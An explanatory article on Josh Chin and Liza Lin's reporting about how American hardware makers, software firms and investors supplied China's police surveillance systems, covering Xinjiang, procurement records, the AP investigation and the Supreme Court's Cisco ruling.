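# Josh Chin on Western companies and investors in China's surveillance industry

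## Josh Chin's reporting and how a police surveillance system is built

Josh Chin is an American journalist who has covered China for The Wall Street Journal for more than a decade. He and his colleague Liza Lin wrote *Surveillance State* (2022), a book about how the Chinese Communist Party uses cameras, phone records and artificial intelligence to govern. Part of the book covers the American hardware and money that went into the systems Chinese police use, a subject the two reporters had already examined in a November 2019 Journal investigation.

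### From a showroom to a book

The reporting began in 2017, when Lin was covering start-ups and noticed how much money was going into facial recognition, as she told Barboza (2022) in *Josh Chin & Liza Lin on How China Developed its ‘All-Seeing’ Surveillance State*. This led the two reporters to SenseTime, a Beijing company with American firms among its backers, which invited them to visit. Staff entered by scanning their faces. A wall-sized screen showed video of the street outside, and software drew a box round every passing pedestrian and vehicle, with a label such as "red shirt" or "green Toyota". SenseTime's staff first mentioned social media firms as customers, then said that the bigger business was with public security bureaus, the local police authorities that buy most of China's surveillance systems.

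Chin told Gaslit Nation's *Chinese Surveillance* (2023), a podcast interview, that start-ups were raising money at that stage and gladly described their work with the police. Much of what the pair learned early on therefore came from companies with a product to sell. The companies became more guarded once the first stories appeared. Later the pair also went through hundreds of procurement documents, the published tenders and contracts showing what an agency wants to buy or has bought.

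In the second half of 2017 the reporting moved to Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where the state has tracked and interned Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. A Journal editor in Hong Kong had heard about checkpoints with iris scanners from a friend who had returned from the region. Chin and a videographer, Clément Bürge, rented a car and drove in from neighbouring Gansu province because they expected surveillance to catch them at the airport. In *Twelve Days in Xinjiang*, published on 19 December 2017, they wrote that Urumqi, the regional capital, "may be one of the most closely surveilled places on earth". Megha Rajagopalan of BuzzFeed News had published on the region's police state on 17 October, according to the references in Amnesty International's *The omnipresent surveillance state*, and Chin readily credits her with getting there first.

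The Journal's series "China's Surveillance State" won the 2018 Gerald Loeb Award for international reporting, an American prize for business journalism. UCLA Anderson, the business school that announces the awards, listed 13 winners, with Chin and Lin first.

In early 2020 China expelled Chin and two Journal colleagues, giving him five days to leave. The government had been attacking the paper over the headline of an opinion column, though Chin says officials knew the news staff had nothing to do with the opinion pages. He and Lin finished the book from outside the country, avoiding the chat apps they knew the authorities watched closely.

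*Surveillance State*, published in September 2022, covers much more than suppliers. It goes back to Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who built a career in the United States before returning to China. ChinaFile published an extract on his life as *The American-Trained Rocket Scientist Who Shaped China’s Surveillance System* (2022). Chin traces the idea of treating society as an engineering problem to Qian and other missile scientists of the 1980s, when the technology could not carry it out. The book's main argument is that the party has borrowed a method from Silicon Valley. Internet companies collect records of behaviour to predict what people will do next, and use those predictions to sell advertising. Chin told Gaslit Nation that the party wants the same kind of prediction so that it can prevent problems such as protests, epidemics and traffic jams. Other chapters follow Chinese systems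 to Uganda and look at surveillance in the United States. The reviewer in Michigan Public's *'Surveillance State' explores China's tech and social media control systems* (2022) thought this wider view was one of the book's strongest traits.

Chin has been the Journal's senior global correspondent since December 2024. Roush (2024), in *WSJ taps Chin as senior global correspondent*, quoted his description of the job as "deeply reported stories where geopolitics collide with tech, money and power." In late 2025 he was reporting on the AI race between the United States and China, the subject of The Wall Street Journal's *Inside the AI Cold War Between the U.S. and China* (2025). Others have continued to study procurement documents. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, described a new report by Mishel Kondi for the research group C4ADS that uses more than 300,000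 procurement records to examine police surveillance in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong.

### What Hikvision, SenseTime and Megvii sell

Hikvision, a camera maker based in Hangzhou, produced nearly a quarter of the world's surveillance cameras in 2019 and sold in more than 150 countries, according to Hot Air's *China's American surveillance state* (2021), a reprinted extract from another author's book. Its customers include police forces in Xinjiang and elsewhere.

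SenseTime sells software that recognises faces and objects in video. Its buyers include police departments across China as well as the social media firms its staff mentioned in the showroom. The software was good by international standards. A commentary in Taipei Times (2021) named SenseTime among the Chinese developers near the top of US government tests, which used images such as mug shots and visa photographs. The US Commerce Department has since put part of the company on its Entity List of foreign organisations to which Americans may sell goods and technology only with a government licence.

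Megvii, also of Beijing, competes with SenseTime. Its best-known product is Face++, facial recognition software that payment and phone companies use to check customers' identities. Megvii sells similar technology to police and city governments. The China Project's *AI superpowers China and the U.S.* (2022) grouped it with specialist AI companies rather than with giants such as Alibaba and Baidu. In interviews about their reporting, Chin and Lin have said much less about Megvii than about SenseTime.

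### From a camera to a police officer

Suppose a woman walks past a camera at a crossing, and the police want to know whether she is on a list.

**Camera.** The lens and sensor turn the scene into digital video. Lin stresses the arrival of Internet Protocol cameras, which send video over a computer network. Older cameras could only record footage to a server, but the authorities can connect the newer ones across a whole city and run recognition software on their combined footage. In CBS News' *China's buildup of the surveillance state*, Lin put the number of cameras the Chinese government can access at about 400 million. Chin has used the same figure, though only some of those cameras can identify people.

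A **network switch** is a box that gathers the streams from many cameras and sends each to the right machine. It does no recognition itself, but the cameras could not work as one system without it.

**Hard drive.** The system stores video because police usually want to review past footage. A camera that produces four megabits a second fills about 43 gigabytes a day. A thousand such cameras produce about 1.3 million gigabytes a month, enough to fill about 130 ten-terabyte drives. Because the drives have to write day and night, manufacturers sell special models for surveillance.

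**Processors.** Software finds the woman's face in the picture and converts it into a list of numbers. It is designed to produce more similar lists for photographs of the same person than for photographs of different people. The system then compares her list with stored ones and reports a match if the similarity passes a set threshold. This work involves a huge amount of repetitive arithmetic, so it suits a GPU, a processor that does many calculations at once. The developer also needs GPUs earlier, to train the software on large collections of faces.

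Suppose a system's threshold is set so that it wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. If its cameras capture 100,000 faces a day and the system checks each one against a list of 10,000 people, it makes a billion comparisons and produces about a thousand false alarms daily. A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more of the people the police are looking for.

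**Central database.** A match is useful only if the stored face has a name attached. China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Josh Chin and Liza Lin* (2022) describes a central identity database in China with the name, age, address and biometric photograph of every adult, which the United States lacks. Police can add commercial records to it. Lin told Barboza that a senior Chinese police officer can sign the warrant for data from Alibaba or Tencent, whereas American police would need a judge.

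**Alert.** The system sends a message to an officer, who decides whether to act. After one such alert, two police cars boxed in the car that Chin and a colleague were driving on a dirt road outside Korla, Xinjiang's second city, and armed officers questioned them. Chin told Coda Story that when he asked how they had found the car, one officer said a camera had recognised its licence plate. Plates are easier to recognise than faces because the software only has to read a few characters and look them up, but the remaining steps are the same.

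Lin told Gaslit Nation that Chinese start-ups had at first seemed to be the ones making money from surveillance systems, because they supplied the algorithms, but other companies supplied the hardware. The table follows Lin's account of who supplied what before October 2022, when the US government cut off China's access to the most powerful chips.

| Stage | Chinese supply | Imported parts |
|---|---|---|
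| Camera | Hikvision and other makers | Chips inside some cameras |
| Network switch | Chinese equipment, from Huawei among others | Equipment from American companies |
| Hard drive | Little | Drives from Seagate and Western Digital (American) and Toshiba (Japanese) |
| Processors | The recognition software, from SenseTime, Megvii and others | High-performance chips from Intel and Nvidia, for training the software and for running it |
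| Central database | The state's own records, and the software that combines them | Processors and drives, as above |
| Alert | Police software and staff | None that Lin singles out |

Few places had every part of the system working. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed some 76,000 procurement notices and related documents from 2004 to May 2020. It found that officials were buying surveillance equipment everywhere, down to the smallest villages, but that coordination remained "partial at best". Lin similarly told Barboza that the police can easily retrace a person's steps after the event, but that the instant alerts used in Xinjiang are not standard across the country. Chin and Lin also told China Leadership Monitor that the state had exaggerated or made up several of the capabilities it claims. They think this hardly weakens the system, because people who believe they are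 being watched will adjust their behaviour anyway.

### Xinjiang and Hangzhou

The chain came nearest to completion in Xinjiang. From 2017 the authorities covered the region with cameras, checkpoints and other sensors and fed the results into one central platform. CETC, a state-owned defence electronics group, supplied the platform, which Chin says was modelled on the kind of system the US military uses to coordinate complicated joint operations. Besides video, according to Chin, the platform took in how much petrol people bought, whether they had been abroad, how often they went to the mosque and prayed, and whether they had a Koran on their phone. The government sent thousands of civil servants into the countryside to collect much of this information on Uyghurs by hand.

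The platform then rated people by the threat that the party saw in them. One system that Chin and Lin examined graded people as safe, average or unsafe. Buying petrol too often or having the wrong friends could count towards an "unsafe" rating, and for a long time the authorities sent people with that rating to internment camps without any legal process. Chin admits that the calculation is "a bit of a black box". There is better evidence for what data went in and what happened to people afterwards than for how the data led to those outcomes, and nobody outside can say how often officials overrode a rating. Lin's remark to Barboza that a million people could lose their freedom "because an algorithm said that they might be a danger" goes further than this evidence supports.

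The book contrasts this with Hangzhou. Lin, who did much of the reporting in the eastern cities, found the same kinds of system there, often from the same manufacturers, being used to manage traffic. Alibaba's "City Brain" project, launched in 2016, used cameras and sensors to count cars, spot accidents and adjust the traffic lights. Within two years, according to the book review *Technology and social control*, Hangzhou fell from fifth to 57th on the list of China's most congested cities. Lin describes a woman who nearly drowned outside the city. The lights recognised her ambulance's licence plate and turned green all the way to the hospital, which halved the journey time. Street wardens used a separate system called City Eye. Their commander told Chin and Lin that in six months his patrols had noted 2,600 possible violations, such as litter and unlicensed street vending, while the cameras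 had noted 19,000.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A city's congestion ranking depends on what other cities do and on its own roads and subway, both of which Lin remembered as undeveloped in the years of Hangzhou's worst jams. The City Eye figures count what the software flagged, which may differ from what was there. Still, the contrast holds however well Hangzhou's traffic lights work, because Chin and Lin's point is that the same products can serve both purposes, and that how they affect residents depends on how the government regards them. Chin told Gaslit Nation about law-abiding city dwellers who lose their homes to a demolition scheme, protest over the compensation, and find the systems that had made their lives convenient used against them.

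This is relevant to the suppliers too. A hard drive or GPU is the same in Hangzhou as in Urumqi, so its maker cannot tell from the product how it will be used.

### Two authors and one book

Chin and Lin wrote the book together, so readers cannot attribute any sentence in it to just one of them. The interviews only partly help. China Leadership Monitor printed joint answers without naming the speaker. CBS News attributed a passage on Silicon Valley's "huge" involvement to Chin in its list of highlights, but to Lin in its transcript of the conversation. They also share material. Lin said in China Media Project's *The State of Surveillance in China* (2022) that a Chinese human-rights activist had warned them in 2017 that Xinjiang was only a prelude for the rest of the country. In Made in China Journal's *Surveillance State*, Chin told what appears to be the same story about a human-rights lawyer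 to whom he had described his first trip to Xinjiang.

Chin and Lin still divided the work roughly between them. Chin did most of the reporting in Xinjiang and went to Uganda. Lin traced the money and worked in the eastern cities, and she usually answers interview questions about chips, hard drives or sanctions. Most of the detailed public statements about Western suppliers are therefore Lin's, and it would be wrong to attribute them to Chin, though nothing suggests that he disagrees. Chin's own clearest statement about these suppliers is in Coda Story, which printed the two reporters' answers separately. He said American technology companies "midwifed" the Chinese surveillance state in the early 2000s and have kept feeding it "with capital and components" because the business is extremely profitable.

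## American hardware in Chinese police surveillance and the dispute over responsibility

Chin's remark to Coda Story summed up a case that he and Lin first made in the Journal on 26 November 2019. *U.S. Tech Companies Prop Up China's Vast Surveillance Network* (Lin and Chin, 2019) traced parts, money and expertise from well-known American companies to the systems that police use in Xinjiang and elsewhere. Lin and Chin wrote that Seagate, Western Digital, Intel and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had "nurtured, courted and profited from" the Chinese surveillance industry, several of them since its infancy. A month before the article appeared, the Trump administration had put eight Chinese surveillance companies, including Hikvision, on the Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang.

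### What procurement documents can prove

The hundreds of procurement documents the two reporters read are useful evidence because officials write them for suppliers rather than for the public. Some name the foreign product the police want and explain why. Haver's study for the security company Recorded Future, *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System*, found several such explanations. In some cases officials wrote that the American product outperformed its Chinese equivalents, and in others the police probably wanted equipment compatible with what a partner agency already had. Either way they cared about the brand, which counts against the idea that they would have accepted any supplier's product.

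Haver also found in the records that police bodies in Xinjiang appeared to have bought at least 481 Seagate and Western Digital hard drives in roughly the first half of 2022. If each held ten terabytes, they could store a month of video from about 3,700 cameras. The drive count is a minimum because it includes only purchases that the agencies published and Haver could find.

A tender proves only that an agency wanted something. A contract proves a purchase, but not that anyone installed the equipment or how the police used it. Police often buy through a reseller or contractor, so a contract can name a manufacturer that never saw it.

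Valentin Weber and Vasilis Ververis, two academic researchers, studied public bidding documents and concluded that Intel processors were "likely being used for surveillance purposes" at the airport in Urumqi, according to Radio Free Asia's *US tech products enable Chinese surveillance in Xinjiang, researchers find* (2021). Their study, published as Top10VPN's *China's Surveillance State* (2021), left open whether Western firms were ignoring their partners' work for the police or did not know about it. Much of the argument over responsibility depends on that question, which procurement documents alone can rarely answer.

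### Switches, hard drives and processors

Hewlett Packard Enterprise owned 49% of H3C, a Chinese maker of network equipment. Lin and Chin reported that H3C's switches had reached Aksu, a city in Xinjiang where satellite images suggest there are several internment camps. According to The Hill's *US tech companies behind much of China’s massive surveillance industry*, Hewlett Packard Enterprise said that its stake gave it no control over H3C, that H3C and resellers had sold standard equipment that businesses commonly use, and that H3C had no part in how the authorities deployed it. Hewlett Packard Enterprise also said it had not known about the sales and was looking into them.

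A shareholder with 49% may be unable to stop a sale, but it is in a good position to ask about one. H3C's products for Chinese law enforcement also included "surveillance network-control systems", according to a summary of the Journal article that YC, a subscriber, posted to a technology mailing list. Although a switch may be general office equipment, that description hardly fits these systems.

Seagate and Western Digital sold hard drives to Hikvision. A Hikvision spokesperson told the Journal that the company had worked in Xinjiang, including on one "education and training center", the Chinese government's term for the camps. Both drive makers said they obeyed the law and were monitoring the situation in Xinjiang. Western Digital added that it did not sell to China's government, which may well be true, though its customer Hikvision did.

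Seagate also seems to have done more than fill Hikvision's orders. Haver, drawing on earlier reports, wrote that the two companies had worked together on the world's first surveillance hard drive and that Seagate had sent engineers to China to develop such products. Seagate therefore knew it was serving the surveillance industry, though it may not have known about any particular camp.

Intel supplied chips to NetPosa, a Chinese surveillance company that Intel had also helped to fund and that served police departments in dozens of cities. Intel spokesperson William Moss told The Hill that in such cases the company does not ship products without "high confidence" that nobody is using them in human rights abuses. He also said that Intel sells general-purpose processors through many distributors and manufacturers, and does not always know what its customers build. These two statements are hard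 to reconcile. If Intel cannot always tell where its chips end up, it can have high confidence only about customers it deals with directly, as it did with NetPosa.

Nvidia is more prominent in the book and in Lin's interviews because facial recognition companies wanted its GPUs. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) reports Nvidia's statement that it does not make surveillance systems or software and does not work with police in China. That statement is about Nvidia's own products and present customers, so it does not address Lin's point that Nvidia had sold chips to the companies that make such systems.

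Dahlia Peterson, a Georgetown University researcher, said in Marketplace's *Chinese surveillance companies on U.S. blacklist still using Silicon Valley components* (2019) that domestic security experts in China had singled out Intel, Nvidia, Western Digital and Seagate as component suppliers.

### The police fairs of the early 2000s

Chin and Lin's book traces the Western contribution back beyond recent component sales to the late 1990s, when China was planning the Golden Shield, a national programme to computerise police work and control the internet. Lin told CBS News that in about 2000 and 2001 the Chinese police held large exhibitions and invited foreign companies to show what they could offer. Sun Microsystems and Cisco came from the United States, Nortel Networks from Canada and Siemens from Germany. The goods on offer included fingerprint databases and filters for the internet firewall.

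Some of these contacts led to sales. Friedemann's *Book review of “Surveillance State”* includes extracts in which Chin and Lin write that Sun helped the Ministry of Public Security build a national fingerprint database. Nortel supplied Shanghai's state-owned telephone company with equipment that could block web addresses at the point where each subscriber went online. The reporters use "midwifed" to mean that foreign companies were involved from the start, selling the police technology that the police could not yet make themselves.

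Lin told Coda Story that the companies' attitude, then and until recently, was "naive optimism and strategic corporate ignorance". The optimism was widespread, and Bill Clinton's White House also expected the internet to loosen the party's control. The charge of strategic ignorance is more serious because it means a company avoids learning how customers use its products for fear of losing business. The book traces the practice to IBM, whose executives in New York shielded themselves from details of how Nazi Germany used the company's punch-card machines.

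The charge is also hard to prove, because outsiders can't easily distinguish a company that chose not to ask from one that never thought to ask. Telling them apart requires internal records or the company's own statements to its customers.

### The companies' defence and Lynch's criticism

The companies have a reasonable defence. Intel cannot inspect every computer that contains one of its general-purpose processors, and each reseller makes it harder for a manufacturer to know who ends up using its products.

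US law also largely permitted the sales. The United States banned exports of military and policing gear to China after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, but sanctions experts told Kang that the ban does not account for newer technologies or general-use products that police can adopt. Haver likewise judged that American companies could very likely sell much of the technology in the study freely. According to Biometric Update's *American companies fed China’s growing surveillance network, report shows*, Republican and Democratic administrations even helped promote such exports. The US government therefore shares any blame for the sales.

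Chin accepts part of this defence. He told Coda Story that chipmakers are right to say they cannot control how every buyer uses their products, and added, "But can they try harder than they are? Almost certainly." This claim is more modest than the one about midwives and easier to defend. Weber and Ververis recommended one way to try harder, by checking the contractors who buy a company's products in China.

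Some companies have gone further by refusing a whole class of customer, which doesn't require tracking each unit. IBM told Kang that it had prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. Thermo Fisher, which makes DNA testing kits, stopped sales in Xinjiang in 2021 and in Tibet in 2024. This approach works less well for hard drives. Seagate may ship one to Hikvision before anyone has decided which city will use it, so its realistic choice is whether to supply Hikvision at all.

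In a 2023 review of the book for Commonweal, Elizabeth Lynch, the founder and editor of the website China Law & Policy, called its chapter on American companies, "Partners in Pre-Crime", "unpersuasive". Lynch argued that most of the chapter's examples come from the early 2000s, when the United States and Britain carried out even more surveillance than China did. Seagate, Western Digital and HP still sell hardware to Chinese companies, but in Lynch's view this does not make them co-creators of the surveillance state. Lynch found the book more convincing on investors.

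Lynch's main example is IBM, which developed the idea of the smart city and some of the early software for it. In 2009 its representatives toured Chinese cities to promote the concept. In Hangzhou, by Lynch's account, they interested the defence group CETC, which later built a data platform that improved life in the city. Police in Xinjiang now use the same platform to round up Uyghurs. "Should IBM be held responsible? And if so, how?" Lynch asked. The account probably oversimplifies, since Alibaba built Hangzhou's best-known system, City Brain, but the question is fair because a company that promotes an idea has little control over what a foreign defence group does with it ten years later.

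Lynch is right that selling a part is different from designing a system, and the 2019 investigation was mostly about parts. The objection about dates is weaker, because Chin and Lin's midwife metaphor is about the system's beginnings, and partnerships from its early years are the right kind of evidence for that. But they would also have to show that the companies helped with the design, or that the police would have struggled without them, and a stall at a trade fair doesn't prove either.

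### The Associated Press investigation

In September 2025 the Associated Press (AP) published an investigation with much better evidence on both points. Kang and his colleagues had tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases from a Chinese surveillance company, along with classified government blueprints that a whistleblower had taken out of China. They interviewed more than 100 people, including engineers, executives, officials and police officers. According to the AP's *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role*, they also collected hundreds of marketing presentations, flyers and posts, and ChinaFile gave them more than 4,000 procurement bids. The investigation won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for international reporting.

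Its findings on IBM are directly relevant to Lynch's example. According to the blueprints, in 2009, the year of the smart city tour, IBM worked on the second phase of the Golden Shield with Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor whose stated aims included to "consolidate Communist Party rule". That August, a month after deadly riots in Xinjiang, IBM cited them in a pamphlet offering Chinese officials technology to "ensure urban safety and stability". This goes well beyond promoting an idea that others later misused. IBM called any such dealings "old, stale interactions" and said it did not know of anyone abusing the old systems today.

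Responsibility is less clear in the case of i2, IBM software that helps police find links between people. Landasoft, a Shanghai company, sold it as IBM's agent, and the leaked emails indicate that its customers included the Xinjiang police. Landasoft then copied i2 to make its own product, which powered the platform that flagged Uyghurs for detention. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has no record of selling i2 to the police in Xinjiang. If the emails are accurate, IBM is responsible for the sales its agent made, but it is much harder to hold IBM responsible for what Landasoft did with a copy after the two stopped working together.

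The marketing material does most damage to the defence that companies cannot know how customers use their goods. Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation* gives examples from companies in the Journal's 2019 article:

| Company | What AP found | The company's answer to AP |
|---|---|---|
| Seagate | A 2022 WeChat post advertising drives "tailor made" for AI video systems, to help police "control key persons" | It adheres to relevant laws and regulations |
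| Western Digital | Promotion in 2024 of its partnership with Uniview, a surveillance company, at a policing trade expo | It adheres to relevant laws and regulations |
| Intel | 2019 marketing about a fingerprint reader developed with Hisign, a supplier to Xinjiang police, and tested with a city police bureau | No technical work with Hisign since 2024; it would "act swiftly" on credible misuse |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise | Sales by HP, from which it later split, of "digital fencing" to Chinese police, according to HP's own posts in 2013 | No comment on the record |

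"Key persons" is the Chinese police term for people on a watch list, who may include dissidents and petitioners as well as criminals. A company that uses the phrase to sell hard drives knows who the end user is and has a fair idea of the use. Seagate advertised this use, so it can hardly claim ignorance of it, although the posts do not show which drives went where and its sales department may have exaggerated.

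AP's summary, that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state, is harder to accept in full. The blueprints are good evidence of design work by IBM, but the findings on many other companies concern sales, advertising or joint projects. AP also found German, Japanese and Korean suppliers, though it judged the American ones by far the biggest. Weber told Kang that "everything was built on American tech" and that China's own capability had been "close to zero". That fits the early years better than the present, since AP reported that the flow of American technology slowed considerably from 2019 and that Chinese companies have built on it and in some cases replaced it.

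Engineers who had worked on Xinjiang's systems told AP that the authorities favoured Chinese hardware but found foreign software irreplaceable, because it performed better and worked with the American-built systems they already had. This included server and database software from Oracle and Microsoft. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that it "knowingly sold technology to the military or police" for updates to the Golden Shield. The engineers' account supports both Lynch's doubt that selling hard drives made a company a co-creator and Chin and Lin's view of how much the police depended on American suppliers.

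It is unclear whether any of this broke the law. Four lawyers told AP that such sales could go against at least the spirit of the export rules at the time. The companies denied this. Raj Bhala, a trade law specialist at the University of Kansas, spoke of "possible violations" and stressed the word "possible".

### The Falun Gong suit against Cisco

A lawsuit against Cisco might have settled when a supplier is liable to the people its customers harm. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sued the company in 2011, alleging that it had developed technology for the Golden Shield that let the authorities identify and seize them. *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026) describes evidence reviewed by AP, including a 2008 presentation in which Cisco said its products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material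 on the web, and other presentations that called such material a "threat". Cisco disputes the allegations. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which backed Cisco in the case, stressed that Commerce Department rules had permitted the company's sales to Chinese police.

The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear civil suits by foreigners over violations of "the law of nations". The statute does not itself give anyone a right to sue. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court said judges might create such a right if the international rule was definite and widely accepted, and if it was prudent for a court to act without Congress. A federal appeals court applied that test in 2023 and let the claims against Cisco proceed.

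The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 23 June 2026 in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that courts may not create any new rights to sue under the statute, that only Congress has the power to do so, and that such suits by their nature interfere with foreign policy. Reuters' *U.S. Supreme Court ends suit alleging Cisco helped China pursue Falun Gong* (2026) reported a six-to-three vote. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) described the ruling as effectively overruling *Sosa*.

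One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows claims against a person who "subjects" someone to torture. The justices held, by a larger majority, that the act does not cover people who only help the torturer.

The Court did not decide whether Cisco had done what the plaintiffs alleged. The trial judge had dismissed the complaint, so no jury weighed the evidence. But foreign victims can no longer use either law to sue an American company for assisting their persecutors, even if they can prove that the company knew what its customer intended. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling shuts out "virtually every future litigant" with a claim under the 1789 statute. The ruling would apply equally to a Uyghur suing Seagate or Intel under that law.

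The Supreme Court majority in the Cisco case suggested that "the political branches or other international actors may well provide redress", a line that the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* quoted critically. Congress could still pass a law letting victims sue suppliers. For now, the companies' main legal risk comes from government enforcement of export controls, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security's order against Seagate over some 7.4 million hard drives that went to Huawei.

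## American money and research behind the surveillance firms

Export controls cover goods and technology but not shares. Hawkins (2020) pointed out in *Banned, But Not Broken* that Americans could still invest in SenseTime after it went on the Entity List in October 2019. Washington has since restricted some investment too. Chin's charge that American companies fed the surveillance state "with capital and components" covers both investment and hardware, which left different kinds of evidence.

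Lin made the claim about money most directly when she told CBS News that American private equity and venture capital firms were "the first companies to give Chinese surveillance startups a leg up". Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies, and private equity firms usually buy into larger ones. Chin and Lin write in their book, in a passage Friedemann reproduces, that such investment lets Americans profit from helping oppressive governments "while keeping their hands relatively clean". How serious this is depends on how much the Chinese companies needed the money and what the investors knew about the companies' customers.

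### The 37 "Safe Cities" companies

In 2018 Chin and Lin went through a list of 37 companies that a Chinese security industry association had honoured for work on "Safe Cities", the industry's term for city-wide police surveillance systems. Lin told Barboza that about half had "some sort of supply chain relationship to American companies".

Their count probably mixes purchases with investments, so "supply chain" seems too narrow a label for it. Lin had just said that the relationship was also financial, and she named Qualcomm, SoftBank and Silver Lake as examples. Qualcomm, a chip company, has both supplied SenseTime and invested in it. Silver Lake is a private equity firm, and SoftBank is a Japanese investor.

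The proportion is decent evidence that American ties were common among the industry's leading companies, but it doesn't measure how much any tie mattered. A company that bought some Qualcomm chips counts the same as one that raised a large sum from Silver Lake. The proportion also doesn't show how common such ties were across the whole industry, because a list of prize-winners will lean towards the large companies that foreign investors are most likely to notice.

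### SenseTime's backers

In *The age of state surveillance*, a podcast interview by The China Project, Lin said that SenseTime's earliest investors included Fidelity, Silver Lake, Qualcomm and IDG. The investment dates support this for only one of the four. The table combines Hawkins's account with Mac's 2019 BuzzFeed News investigation, *US Universities And Retirees Are Funding The Technology Behind China's Surveillance State*, and a 2023 teaching case from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Silverlake in China*.

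| Date | Amount raised | Investors included |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $10 million | IDG Capital |
| April 2018 | $600 million | Alibaba, Qualcomm |
| May 2018 | $620 million | Silver Lake, Fidelity International, Tiger Global, Hopu |
| September 2018 | $1 billion | SoftBank, Huaxing |

IDG, then an American venture capital firm, is now Chinese-owned. It invested $10 million in SenseTime the year the company was founded, when that amount could make a real difference. But SenseTime was so new that it had few customers for an investor to worry about.

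By the spring of 2018, SenseTime was worth $4.5 billion, and that year it raised about $2.5 billion from investors including SoftBank and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, according to Taipei Times (2019). The state-owned Bank of China had also been an early backer. SenseTime could probably have found the money elsewhere if every American investor had refused.

But these later investors had much better information about SenseTime's customers. The company had told Chin and Lin about its police business in 2017, and the Journal had published the story. In January 2018 The New Yorker reported that SenseTime acknowledged working with public security bureaus. In April its chief executive, Xu Li, told the news site Quartz that about 30% of its clients were "government-related", and during the year the company told the American broadcaster NPR that it was working with 40 local police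 forces. Its marketing material advertised a surveillance platform that could trace the routes of up to 200,000 "targets". An investor putting in tens or hundreds of millions of dollars would normally ask who the customers were, and could have found the answer in these news reports.

A private equity investor in SenseTime told Mac anonymously that their firm had weighed the human rights issues and gone ahead because the deal promised large gains. Silver Lake declined to comment to Mac, and Qualcomm did not reply. Fidelity told Hawkins that it recognised "valid concerns" about surveillance in Xinjiang, had raised them with SenseTime and had been "assured of their strict compliance procedures". In May 2020, seven months after the blacklisting, the investment database PitchBook still listed Fidelity, Silver Lake, Qualcomm and Tiger Global as shareholders. Lin and Hawkins both count Fidelity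 as American, but the NYU case names the investor as Fidelity International, which is a separate company from Fidelity Investments of Boston.

SenseTime told Mac, "We have no direct business in Xinjiang", and said it was not aware of anyone using its technology there. The quoted denial covers only direct business. Until March 2019, SenseTime held 51% of a joint venture with Leon Technology, a Xinjiang company that supplied surveillance systems to the local government. Current and former employees of Infinova, a New Jersey camera maker, told Mac that Infinova had used SenseTime software in surveillance systems in several Chinese cities, including in Xinjiang. A month before the blacklisting, Xu told Bloomberg News that police were using the company's technology after buying it through third parties. SenseTime may have been unaware of particular uses, but it had good reason to look for them.

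### Intel and NetPosa

NetPosa, which makes video surveillance systems, is a better example of early American help. Intel's venture capital arm made a "strategic investment" in the company in 2010, according to China Digital Times. Strategic investors usually hope to do business with a company as well as profit from its shares. Intel gave NetPosa chips and "technical solutions" as well as seed money, according to The Hill's summary of the Journal's reporting. NetPosa's customers came to include China's Ministry of Public Security as well as the city police forces, and it reportedly did surveillance work in Xinjiang. Intel was still supplying the chips in November 2019.

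Intel's defence about resold processors does not hold for NetPosa, a company it had funded and helped with its technology. The timing of the funding counts in Intel's favour. In 2010 it could have known that NetPosa was in the surveillance business, but it could hardly have foreseen that the state would begin mass internment in Xinjiang seven years later. Continuing to supply NetPosa in 2019 is harder to defend, because by then journalists had been reporting on the region's police state for two years.

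NetPosa and SenseTime also had a joint venture called SenseNets, in which SenseTime held 49%. Victor Gevers, a Dutch hacker who looks for privacy breaches, discovered that SenseNets had left a database open on the internet for months. It contained location records for more than 2.6 million people in Xinjiang, tagged by ethnicity, and 28% of them were Uyghurs. "It was clearly meant as a database for security purposes," Gevers told Hawkins. Hawkins writes that SenseTime had sold its stake by then, citing "business considerations", but Mac says it got out quietly after news reports of its involvement.

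So two companies with American backers had owned the firm that kept this police database. The American backers stood to gain from the database, as they did from SenseTime's selfie-retouching software. That does not mean American money paid for the database, because nobody can trace investors' money to a particular product once it is in a company's accounts.

### How a pension fund comes to own a surveillance company

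Many more Americans had a stake in these companies through the investment firms that managed their money. Most of the evidence for this comes from Mac's investigation rather than from Chin and Lin. Mac used PitchBook and public financial disclosures to find six well-known universities and at least 19 public pension plans with an indirect interest in SenseTime or Megvii. The true numbers are probably higher, because not every institution has to publish its investments.

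Fourteen of the pension plans had a stake in SenseTime through Silver Lake. They included the plan for teachers in Texas and CalPERS, which manages the pensions of California's public employees and is the largest public pension fund in the United States. The University of Michigan and the Rockefeller Foundation had money in the IDG fund that backed SenseTime in 2014.

Megvii's American money came largely through two venture capital firms. Qiming, based in China, first invested in 2014 and took part in a $100 million round in late 2016. The endowments of Princeton, Duke and MIT had committed money to Qiming, and one of its later funds had money from the Mayo Clinic and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity. GGV Capital, a Californian firm, joined a $750 million round in 2019, using money from investors including the University of Texas System, Northwestern University and the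 Oregon State Treasury.

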